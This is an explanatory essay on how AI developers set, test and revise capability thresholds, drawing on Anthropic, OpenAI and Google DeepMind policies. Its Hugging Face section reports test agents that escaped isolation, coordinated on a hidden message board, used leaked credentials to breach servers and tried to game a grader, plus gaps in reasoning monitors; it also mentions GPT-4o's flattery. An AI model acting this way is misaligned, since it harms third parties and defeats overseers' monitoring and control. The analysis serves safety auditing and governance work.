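Safeguards can make it harder to tell whether a threshold is too strict. Independent testers of Fable 5 found that its safeguards refused or rerouted some of their questions. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* adds that a score obtained with the classifiers on can change, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. An auditor needs to test the model without its safeguards to judge the threshold, and with them to judge what users get.

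Raising a threshold because its filter annoys people can be dangerous, since the developer may also lose the monitoring and the protection of the weights that the threshold required. A filter that refuses less is an improvement only if it still stops attackers, so the auditor has to measure how often it refuses harmless requests together with how often it lets harmful ones through. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* measures both for 52 models, using one set of questions that they should refuse and another of 144 that they should always answer.

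### Safeguards and tests that outlast their usefulness

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company turned on its stricter biology safeguards in May 2025 and kept them for more than nine months without compelling evidence either way. An auditor could ask which result would have persuaded Anthropic to remove them. If nobody can name one, the company should defend the safeguards as permanent.

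Strict requirements also take up the time of the people best placed to improve them. Karnofsky writes that safety staff often do much of the work of complying with a policy, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose. Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data could leave its network, to make its models' weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights led the company to neglect more ordinary security.

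A policy can also be too strict about which tests it requires. If it requires the same list before every release, testers may spend weeks on question sets that are now too easy to measure what strong models can do, as two of OpenAI's biology sets may be. An auditor can ask when each test last changed a decision, and what the testers would do with the time if they could drop it.

### How a strict rule can produce lax findings

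If crossing a threshold triggers very costly duties, the developer gains by not declaring it crossed. In the earlier invented example, a developer that counted only its own losses would add $50 million of safeguards only once the chance of danger passed 33%. If declaring a crossing meant a pause costing $2 billion instead, the developer would pause only above 95%. For society as a whole, the pause is worthwhile above about 29%. When the chance of danger is between 29% and 95%, the developer should pause but has a financial reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

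Staff can skew the result without lying. They can choose the narrower reading of a definition, stop trying to draw out the model's ability a little early, or ask for one more test. An auditor can look for a pattern across several decisions. If eight decisions were each equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight favouring the company would be 1 in 256. The company can make this kind of skew harder to introduce by writing down how it reads the definition before it sees any results.

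Karnofsky describes this pressure from inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public.

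Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable, but he took part in making them.

Karnofsky proposes setting ambitious but achievable goals and reporting the risk separately, so that an alarming finding doesn't automatically bring ruinous consequences. The classifiers are Karnofsky's main evidence that achievable goals work. Making models resist attempts to trick them required help from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got as far without the policy.

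A critic replying beneath the post drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if the prospect of a pause put pressure on the company's risk assessments, that should cast doubt on its ability to govern itself. The critic added that removing the pause leaves the company free to release unsafe models, and that the conflict between safety and commercial success will only grow. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was psychological and did not come from executives, and that feeling it is no more a failure of governance than a person's reluctance to admit a mistake. This is a fair defence of the staff, but it doesn't give outsiders more reason to trust their findings.

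Williams and Freund take a position between the two. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, but they object that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that the company help create independent reviewers by committing to work with them.

An outside assessor who loses no money from a pause has no financial reason to wait for 95% certainty. But good assessors are hard to find. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends at the nonprofits that might do the job, and could become donors to those nonprofits. An assessor who depends on the developer for its next contract may share the developer's incentive to a lesser degree. And if an assessor made an unreasonable public judgement from confidential evidence, the company would struggle to rebut it.

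Outside assessors also don't solve the problem of requirements that can't be met. If an assessor declared that a model had crossed a threshold, and nobody could build the required protections in time, the company would probably change its policy. OpenAI did declare that Astra had passed the Critical threshold, despite considerable downsides for the company, but it was able to meet its own requirements and release the model within weeks. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies are more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when they can meet the resulting requirements.

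Lighter duties alone don't settle disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, crossing the automated-research threshold mainly commits the company to pursuing goals in its own safety roadmap, yet METR and Anthropic still disagreed about whether the July models had crossed it. The threshold's unclear definition may explain the disagreement just as well as any reluctance to declare it crossed. Outsiders can't tell which was the cause while the company that benefits from the decision also makes it.

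## How to recognise a threshold that is too loose

A threshold that is too loose gets in nobody's way, so users don't complain about it. The developer may discover the problem only after a model has done harm, but an auditor can look for four signs, some of which appear earlier:

- A model rated below the threshold causes the kind of harm that the threshold was meant to prevent.
- Staff see a near miss, an event that could easily have caused serious harm, and carry on without reviewing it.
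- Users find abilities or bad behaviour after release that the developer's tests didn't reveal.
- Safeguards begin at public release, although the model could already do damage during training or testing.

Any of these signs shows that something was too lax, whether the threshold, the test, the rules about where safeguards apply, or the way staff follow those rules. All four came into question in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

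### The Hugging Face incident

Two of the models OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws, took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), OpenAI had rated Sol High rather than Critical for cybersecurity because, in tests, it couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by itself.

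The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had assessed its previous models as High, it named Sol but didn't mention the research model.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet, and used leaked login details and unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. Between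 July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many had already worked out the answers they needed, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automated check on how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

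OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff decided the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, and the company resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

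Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20.

### What OpenAI wasn't monitoring, and what it changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it ran them mainly on the coding agents its staff used and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It didn't run them on these tests because it had underestimated what the research model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web). It had also switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

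After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It also plans to check the behaviour of models it will never release, and to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was also responding to the first evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, so it is hard to say how much it would have changed because of the Hugging Face incident alone.

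### Would the public safeguards have prevented it?

In September OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time "would have prevented" the incident. In its August technical report, it had claimed only that they would have detected it.

The evidence comes from tests that OpenAI ran afterwards and calls preliminary. Adding the instructions and software that surround a model in OpenAI's products could cut attempts to break into other infrastructure to less than a hundredth of their former rate. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked.

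If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. Seven agents could hardly have repeated an operation that depended on hundreds sharing their discoveries, but they might have managed a smaller break-in, since a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face passwords that the others later used.

Detecting an attack doesn't stop it unless someone acts on the alert. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert in June, but staff let the run continue. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident and then tested them on the same incident, so they were likely to do well.

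The classifiers would almost certainly have worked, but only by stopping the test, because ExploitGym tasks involve writing attacks, which the classifiers are designed to block. A developer measuring dangerous abilities has to turn off some protections, so it needs others, such as isolation and monitoring, that don't interfere with the measurement.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its claim. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had unusually good access, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their brief didn't include the earlier warnings, OpenAI's remedies or the claims in its technical report. The claim offers some reassurance about the products customers use, but much less about OpenAI's research, where the break-in happened.

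### Threshold, scope or enforcement?

Some outside experts thought OpenAI had misjudged whether the models crossed its threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, both said that the research model appeared to meet the definition of Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Johnson added that the wording left room for dispute, because one of the two conditions requires exploits "of all severity levels".

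OpenAI concluded that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the other condition, a new kind of attack on a hardened target. Yet it called Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI could argue that no single agent could have done this, because it took hundreds working together, some with far more computing than customers can use. But the definition doesn't specify how many copies of a model may cooperate. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run, so testing agents individually would have underestimated the danger.

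One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had discovered and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but it failed to get wider access. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Sol couldn't complete such attacks by itself. OpenAI had warned in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that its benchmarks couldn't cover every use of a model, including its use alongside "other tools", which in this case included several hundred other agents.

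A lower threshold might not have helped, though, because OpenAI was running the test partly to find out how capable its models were. A developer can't use the result of a test to decide how carefully to run it, so it has to choose the precautions assuming the model will succeed.

The clearest failure was therefore that neither OpenAI's strongest safeguards nor its monitoring covered an experimental model in a hacking test. The safeguards were on its products, and the monitoring was on the research it considered riskiest. The company's written policies had a similar gap, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models released outside the company and only "in some cases internally".

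In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that a High rating should have triggered for large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. In July the agents worked for days, and Johnson asked where the safeguards were. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the April 2025 version's attention to internal risks but found its planned safeguards against misbehaving models inadequate.

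Enforcement also failed. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on June 27 and investigated until they understood it, the July tests would probably not have started as they did. Monitoring more of the research wouldn't have been enough, since staff could have dismissed the extra alerts too. OpenAI needed both wider monitoring and a rule that made stopping the default.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

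A release can also go wrong in a way that no capability threshold covers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had scored well on standard tests and seemed popular with the small group of users who tried it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their doubts, so it relied on the positive results and released the update. It later decided that concerns like these could block a release even when test results are good.

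Flattery isn't one of the dangerous abilities that thresholds cover, so stricter thresholds wouldn't have caught it. The fault was in the ordinary release process, which gave more weight to a favourable score than to a tester's judgement. User ratings were a particularly poor check, because people often enjoy flattery. A developer could decide before testing begins that if two experts independently object, the release must wait until someone has explained what they noticed.

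### Attacks by people using AI

Evidence of deliberate misuse also grew in 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the rate in spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

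OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September, but the timing is weak evidence against that or any other particular release. The British agency described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Resold access suggests that a developer's checks on its customers failed, whatever its threshold. With open models, the relevant decision was to publish the weights, but several companies have done so and attackers can switch between their models.

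The agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. A threshold for finding unknown flaws in hardened systems wouldn't cover a model that helps thousands of people carry out familiar attacks on poorly defended ones. If those attacks cause most of the damage, developers need a lower threshold that covers them, or stronger safeguards on models that are already past it.

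It was much easier to establish who was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in because both OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept records. When the companies compared their records, they found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's investigators found the address of an OpenAI server. Nobody keeps such records for a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately.

### Why a quiet year proves little

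Serious incidents are too rare to show quickly whether a threshold is in the right place. In an invented example, a well-placed threshold allows an average of one serious breach every five years, and a loose one allows three. The chance of a year without a breach is 82% with the first threshold and 55% with the second. Such a year is therefore only 1.5 times as likely with the well-placed threshold as with the loose one.

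If the developer notices only one breach in five, the chance of seeing none in a year rises to 96% with the well-placed threshold and 89% with the loose one. The ratio of these chances falls to about 1.1, so a year with no observed breaches is almost no evidence that the threshold is well placed.

Developers do miss incidents. Anthropic did not find that its models had broken into real systems until after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It searched 141,006 test runs and found six (about 1 in 23,500) in which Claude models had reached the systems of three organisations, the Japanese site TechFeed reported. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The blogger Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*,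 suspects that other major incidents remain undiscovered.

A developer that looks harder for unauthorised actions will also find more of them. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved Sol. A company that reports no such actions may have better-behaved models, or it may not have looked. An auditor should ask how many runs the company searched, and whether it planted known incidents among them to test how many its search would find.

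### What near-miss reporting adds

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Two years after the crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports promptly. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and warn the industry about hazards.

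In the invented example, if there were 50 near misses for every serious breach, the well-placed threshold would produce about 10 near misses a year and the loose one about 30. A developer could notice that difference within months, without waiting for a breach. The comparison works only if near misses have the same causes as serious breaches and staff keep reporting the same share of them, since a rise may just mean that people have become more willing to report.

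Reports also help investigators find causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and heavy industry study both individual cases and patterns across many of them. A good review of the June 27 alert would have covered whether the staff on duty made a mistake, why they could let the run continue without understanding it, and why the team that had seen the same behaviour in May hadn't reached the people who needed to know. METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

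A developer has to define a near miss in advance, or busy staff will explain each one away. The definition could include any agent that reaches a network it shouldn't, uses a password nobody gave it, or communicates with agents that should be hidden from it. Each case would stop the run until someone outside the team had reviewed it. OpenAI's agents did all three before July, so the company would have had several occasions to stop under this rule. The company would also have needed to share its findings with competitors, since several of them were running similar tests at the time.

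### When the first serious incident can't be undone

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". It was serious, but the companies had time to learn from it because they could replace the stolen passwords, rebuild the affected systems and lock away the research model. OpenAI also had time to learn from the GPT-4o update, which it could withdraw within days.

An engineered virus or copied model weights cannot be recalled once they have spread. A developer that waits for an incident of this kind before tightening its threshold may therefore act too late to prevent the harm. There may also be no smaller incident to warn it, because an attacker making a biological weapon would try to keep failed attempts secret. The first event anyone noticed could be the outbreak.

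A developer has to set capability thresholds before any incident has shown where they should be. It should tighten a threshold when near misses show that the danger is closer than expected, but it shouldn't loosen one just because nothing has happened yet.

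## Revising a threshold without weakening the commitment

A developer that has set a threshold in the wrong place should move it. But a threshold is also a promise about what the developer will do when a model gains a dangerous ability, and a developer can get out of an inconvenient promise by editing it. Outsiders therefore have to judge a revision by what it changes, regardless of how the developer describes it.

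### Four kinds of change

A model meets the hypothetical threshold introduced at the beginning if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them unaided. The developer could revise this threshold in four ways.

| Kind of change | Example | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the wording | "Many" becomes "at least five", the number testers had always used | Nothing, because the same models cross |
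| Aiming better at the same harm | Testers switch from outdated software to the kind hospitals run | Different models may cross, but the company accepts no more risk |
| Moving the line | "At least five" becomes "at least twenty" | More capable models escape the safeguards |
| Changing what crossing requires | A crossing used to stop the release, and now it only adds monitoring | The same models cross, with less protection |

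A company can also make its policy stricter by moving the threshold or changing the requirements, and probably only its customers would object. The problem arises when it loosens the policy and describes the change as a clarification or better targeting.

The wording of a revised threshold may not show whether the commitment has been weakened. In the earlier calculation, the developer tolerated an added risk of 1,000 in a million a year and expected 200 attempts a year, so it set its threshold at a sixfold increase in attackers' chance of success. If it learned that there were only 100 attempts a year, it could raise the threshold to 11-fold and accept the same risk. If it still expected 200 attempts, an 11-fold threshold would mean accepting a risk of 2,000 in a million, twice its limit. The new text would be identical in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only if the developer publishes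 its limit and the estimates behind the threshold.

A change in the requirements is even easier to overlook, because the wording of the threshold stays the same. An 11-fold model adds 200 in a million if its safeguards deny help to 90% of the 200 attempts. If the company lowers its standard so that safeguards need to deny help to only half of the attempts, the same model adds 1,000 in a million.

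An auditor can check a supposed clarification of a threshold by applying the old and new wordings to every model the company has already judged. If any verdict changes, the revision is more than a clarification. If none does, the auditor should also apply both wordings to a model slightly stronger than the latest one, since the company will have to judge such a model next.

### Anthropic's revisions

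Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The table lists the most important revisions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them in the policy, in its change log or on the company's policy page.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that could survive and copy itself unaided triggered stricter safeguards | It triggers more tests and faster preparation of safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability doesn't require those safeguards |
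| October 2024 | Full tests after at most three months of improvements | Six months | Frequent testing crowded out better testing |
| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | The stricter security standard left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Attackers are more likely to get an unguarded model by tricking it than by stealing it |
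| February 2026 | Fixed safeguards for future levels, and an implied pause if they weren't ready | Existing safeguards stay, with public goals and risk reports for the future | If one company paused, less careful ones could take the lead |
| April 2026 | The research threshold didn't settle what had to double | AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found two meanings |
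| July 2026 | The research threshold didn't settle whether AI that only offsets a slowdown counts | It doesn't count | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |

Anthropic's revised policy requires only further study and preparation when a model reaches the self-replication threshold, whereas the earlier version required stricter safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it had chosen self-replication in 2023 partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. The same revision also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for AI research.

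Anthropic changed its testing schedule after missing a deadline. It reported finishing its latest tests three days later than the three-month rule allowed. It had also not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, which it then dropped. The three-day delay made no difference to anybody's safety, and better tests are a good reason for a longer interval. But when a company relaxes a rule it has just broken, outsiders will reasonably want evidence that the rule was a bad one.

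The same version lowered a security standard already in force. Anthropic removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. It explained that these models had not reached harmful levels of ability.

Anthropic published the revision about insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and activated the stricter standard. The argument for the change is partly convincing. The main danger was that large numbers of amateurs would get help with biological weapons, and few employees had the skill to steal a model. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give everyone a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a weakness in a classifier.

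Karnofsky later wrote that some people inside the company had thought the standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access. He thought meeting that goal was unrealistic in the time available. So the revision also made the standard one that Anthropic could meet, a reason left out of the change log. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since staff read a standard most closely shortly before they have to meet it.

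In its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic openly changed what crossing its higher thresholds requires. It also dropped the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which attracted less notice. According to Williams and Freund, a model crossed that lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then had to write a case showing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The remaining threshold is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

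On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the lower threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in a rewrite. Opus 4.6 can't have caused the rewrite, because Karnofsky had been working towards one for a year. But it meant that Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its next models had crossed a line they were probably close to.

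The rewrite also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of dangers, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy. They suggest Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic could have explained this in one sentence in the change log.

Anthropic described the April 2026 rewording as a clarification, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its change log. The reading it chose was the more natural one, because the February text referred to AI progress, not researchers. But Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would have to become about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. For anyone who had understood the threshold to mean doubled productivity, the clarification therefore raised it about fivefold.

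The July rewording is harder to classify. Anthropic argues that if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may not accelerate, so the danger it has in mind hasn't arrived. This is a reasonable way to target runaway self-improvement, but it makes the threshold depend on things other than the model. If a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI restored it, the model would be below the threshold, even though the same model could be past it with a normal supply of chips.

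The rewording took effect a week before July 15, the date of the models that METR reviewed and thought might have crossed the threshold. It kept Anthropic below the threshold only briefly. By the autumn, according to Zinner, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and the November filing followed.

Anthropic also strengthened outside checks in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, it limited the right to read unredacted reports, which all staff with regular clearance had held, to a group of at least 200. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of the material. The policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now read the full report to check.

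### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in the AGORA policy database, OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited both the release and the development of models based on their level of risk, and created a Preparedness team to do the assessments. The framework had four risk levels, from low to critical, which OpenAI reduced to two, High and Critical, in April 2025.

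Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is less of a retreat than it sounds because the two frameworks measured different things. In 2023, OpenAI based release decisions on a model's grade with safeguards in place, so a very capable model could be released if its safeguards brought the grade down to medium. High and Critical now describe the model's ability before safeguards, and the safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

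The main loss in the revision was a stated standard for the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI would have had to show under the old rule that Astra's safeguards reduced its cyber risk to medium, a level the framework described, while the new rule required it to judge that they had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient, but the company's leaders still make the judgement, and they have more discretion than they had with a named level.

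In the same update, OpenAI stopped setting risk levels for persuasion. According to Fortune, it said it would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. A threshold requires the company to test for an ability before release, whereas terms of service take effect only once someone is using the model, and a propagandist can ignore them until caught.

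Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions to its safety framework mostly filled gaps. The original version, from May 2024, set critical capability levels without specifying the protections each would need. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each, with a particularly high one for models that could automate AI research. It also added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

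In 2025 one leading developer removed a threshold for influencing people and another introduced one. Neither had seen a persuasive model cause a catastrophe, or evidence that one couldn't. Since then the EU's Code has required its signatories to set tiers for harmful manipulation, so a company that wants to comply can no longer drop the subject from all its documents.

OpenAI announced another rewrite on August 18, 2026. Axios reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023 and that models were now reaching levels its writers had only imagined. OpenAI said the new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and better reflect the environments in which future models operate. The old framework concentrated on models' abilities, but the Hugging Face break-in had shown that risk also depends heavily on where a model runs and who is watching it.

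OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On September 28, it said it was working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training runs, but did not make clear whether this was part of the same rewrite. Its stricter rules on monitoring have been in force since August, but they are spread across a series of announcements. Applying the rules early is better than waiting for a finished document, but having them in several places makes it harder to tell what OpenAI is currently committed to, or to notice if the final text omits a requirement from August.

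A reorganisation could weaken a threshold as much as a change in wording, because somebody needs the time and authority to declare that a model has crossed it. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

When OpenAI publishes the new framework, it could show what changed by grading three models under both the old and new versions: GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the new wording put Astra below Critical, or left the research model below it, readers would want to know why.

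### Tests for a sound revision

These histories suggest six tests that outsiders can apply to any revision.

1. The company is guarding against the same harm as before, or admits that it isn't.
2. New evidence about the danger or the safeguards explains the change. A launch date doesn't count as evidence, and neither does the discovery that a requirement is expensive.
3. No model awaiting a decision benefits. The simplest way to ensure this is to judge every model already in testing by the old rule.
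4. Protection doesn't fall below its present level.
5. The company publishes the old and new text together, with the differences marked.
6. Somebody who gains nothing from a release approves the change.

OpenAI met the third test on September 1, 2026, when it rated Astra Critical under the existing framework. It had announced during Astra's assessment that it would rewrite the framework, and could have waited for more convenient wording.

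The fourth test should require a level of protection rather than particular tools. Anthropic's current policy does this for biological and chemical weapons by allowing the details of its safeguards to change as long as they remain at least as robust. Engineers can then replace a classifier with a better one without breaking the commitment.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a useful model for recording revisions. When the company completes or substantially changes one of its safety goals, it archives the original wording with the date it set the goal and the target date. Readers can see what it first promised without having saved a copy. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification.

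The table applies the first five tests to three of Anthropic's revisions.

| Test | Insiders left out, May 2025 | Implied pause dropped, February 2026 | Research threshold reworded, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm, or change admitted | Passes: the same weapons, and the log names the thieves it leaves out | Mostly passes: the policy's introduction admits the main change, but the policy doesn't explain the dropped dangers | Passes: the log describes the case it excludes |
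| New evidence | Fails: an argument about how theft happens, with no new data | Partly: experience of working under the policy, but no sign that the danger had shrunk | Partly: discussion exposed a case the wording hadn't settled |
| No waiting model benefits | Fails: the standard applied to a model eight days later | Doubtful: the next models escaped the lower research threshold | Doubtful: Anthropic used the new wording on models a week later |
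| Protection doesn't fall | Unclear: Anthropic lowered the standard before it took effect | Passes for existing safeguards, fails for promised ones | Passes |
| Old and new text together | Passes | Partly: both versions are public, but Anthropic's page listed no marked-up comparison | Passes |

None of the three clearly passes the sixth test. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust appoints some of the board members, so management isn't simply approving its own work. But the company doesn't need the trust's consent, and no outside reviewer has a vote.

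The February rewrite has the most mixed results on the tests. It made by far the largest change to Anthropic's commitments, yet it does no worse in the table than the footnote about insiders, because the company explained it at length and kept its existing safeguards. Openness is a reason to trust a company's description of a revision, but a company can openly abandon a good promise. Readers should therefore judge how much protection was lost by the second and fourth tests and the size of the change, not by the number of passes.

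As of late May, Anthropic's policy page had no comparison for the version that changed most, although it had one for each of the small revisions that followed. A full rewrite produces a messy comparison, so the company could instead have published a table marking each old commitment as kept, changed or dropped.

The second and fourth tests can also conflict. If a good laboratory trial showed that a model gave amateurs no useful help, the evidence would support removing its safeguards, but removing them would lower the level of protection. If no evidence could justify lowering it, safeguards adopted because of a false alarm would be permanent. The company can avoid the conflict by writing down before the trial which result would justify removing the safeguards, and having an outside expert confirm that the trial produced it.

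The third test is the easiest to fail by accident, since a company that releases models every few months always has one waiting. That is a reason to delay the effect of any revision except an urgent tightening, rather than to ignore the test. If Anthropic had published its narrower security standard in May 2025 but applied it only from the next model onwards, it would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against skilled insiders or say openly that it couldn't.

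### The dispute over the dropped pause

The argument over the February rewrite is partly about what Anthropic had promised. It had called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, so the commitment was always conditional. Williams and Freund report that many readers still thought the pause was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Others argue that the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests.

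Some critics say Anthropic benefited from appearing to be bound and then turned out not to be. This is a stronger complaint than disappointment with the new rules, since someone who had joined the company because of the promise, or argued that voluntary policies made strict laws unnecessary, could not go back and decide differently. Critics also have less reason to believe the new commitments, even if they are all sensible, because they now know the company may revise them when they become hard to keep.

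Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, and takes much of the responsibility for the change. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and always expected the first version to need correcting. He wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and produce some agreement about the risks. A substantial pause by one company acting alone was never his main aim.

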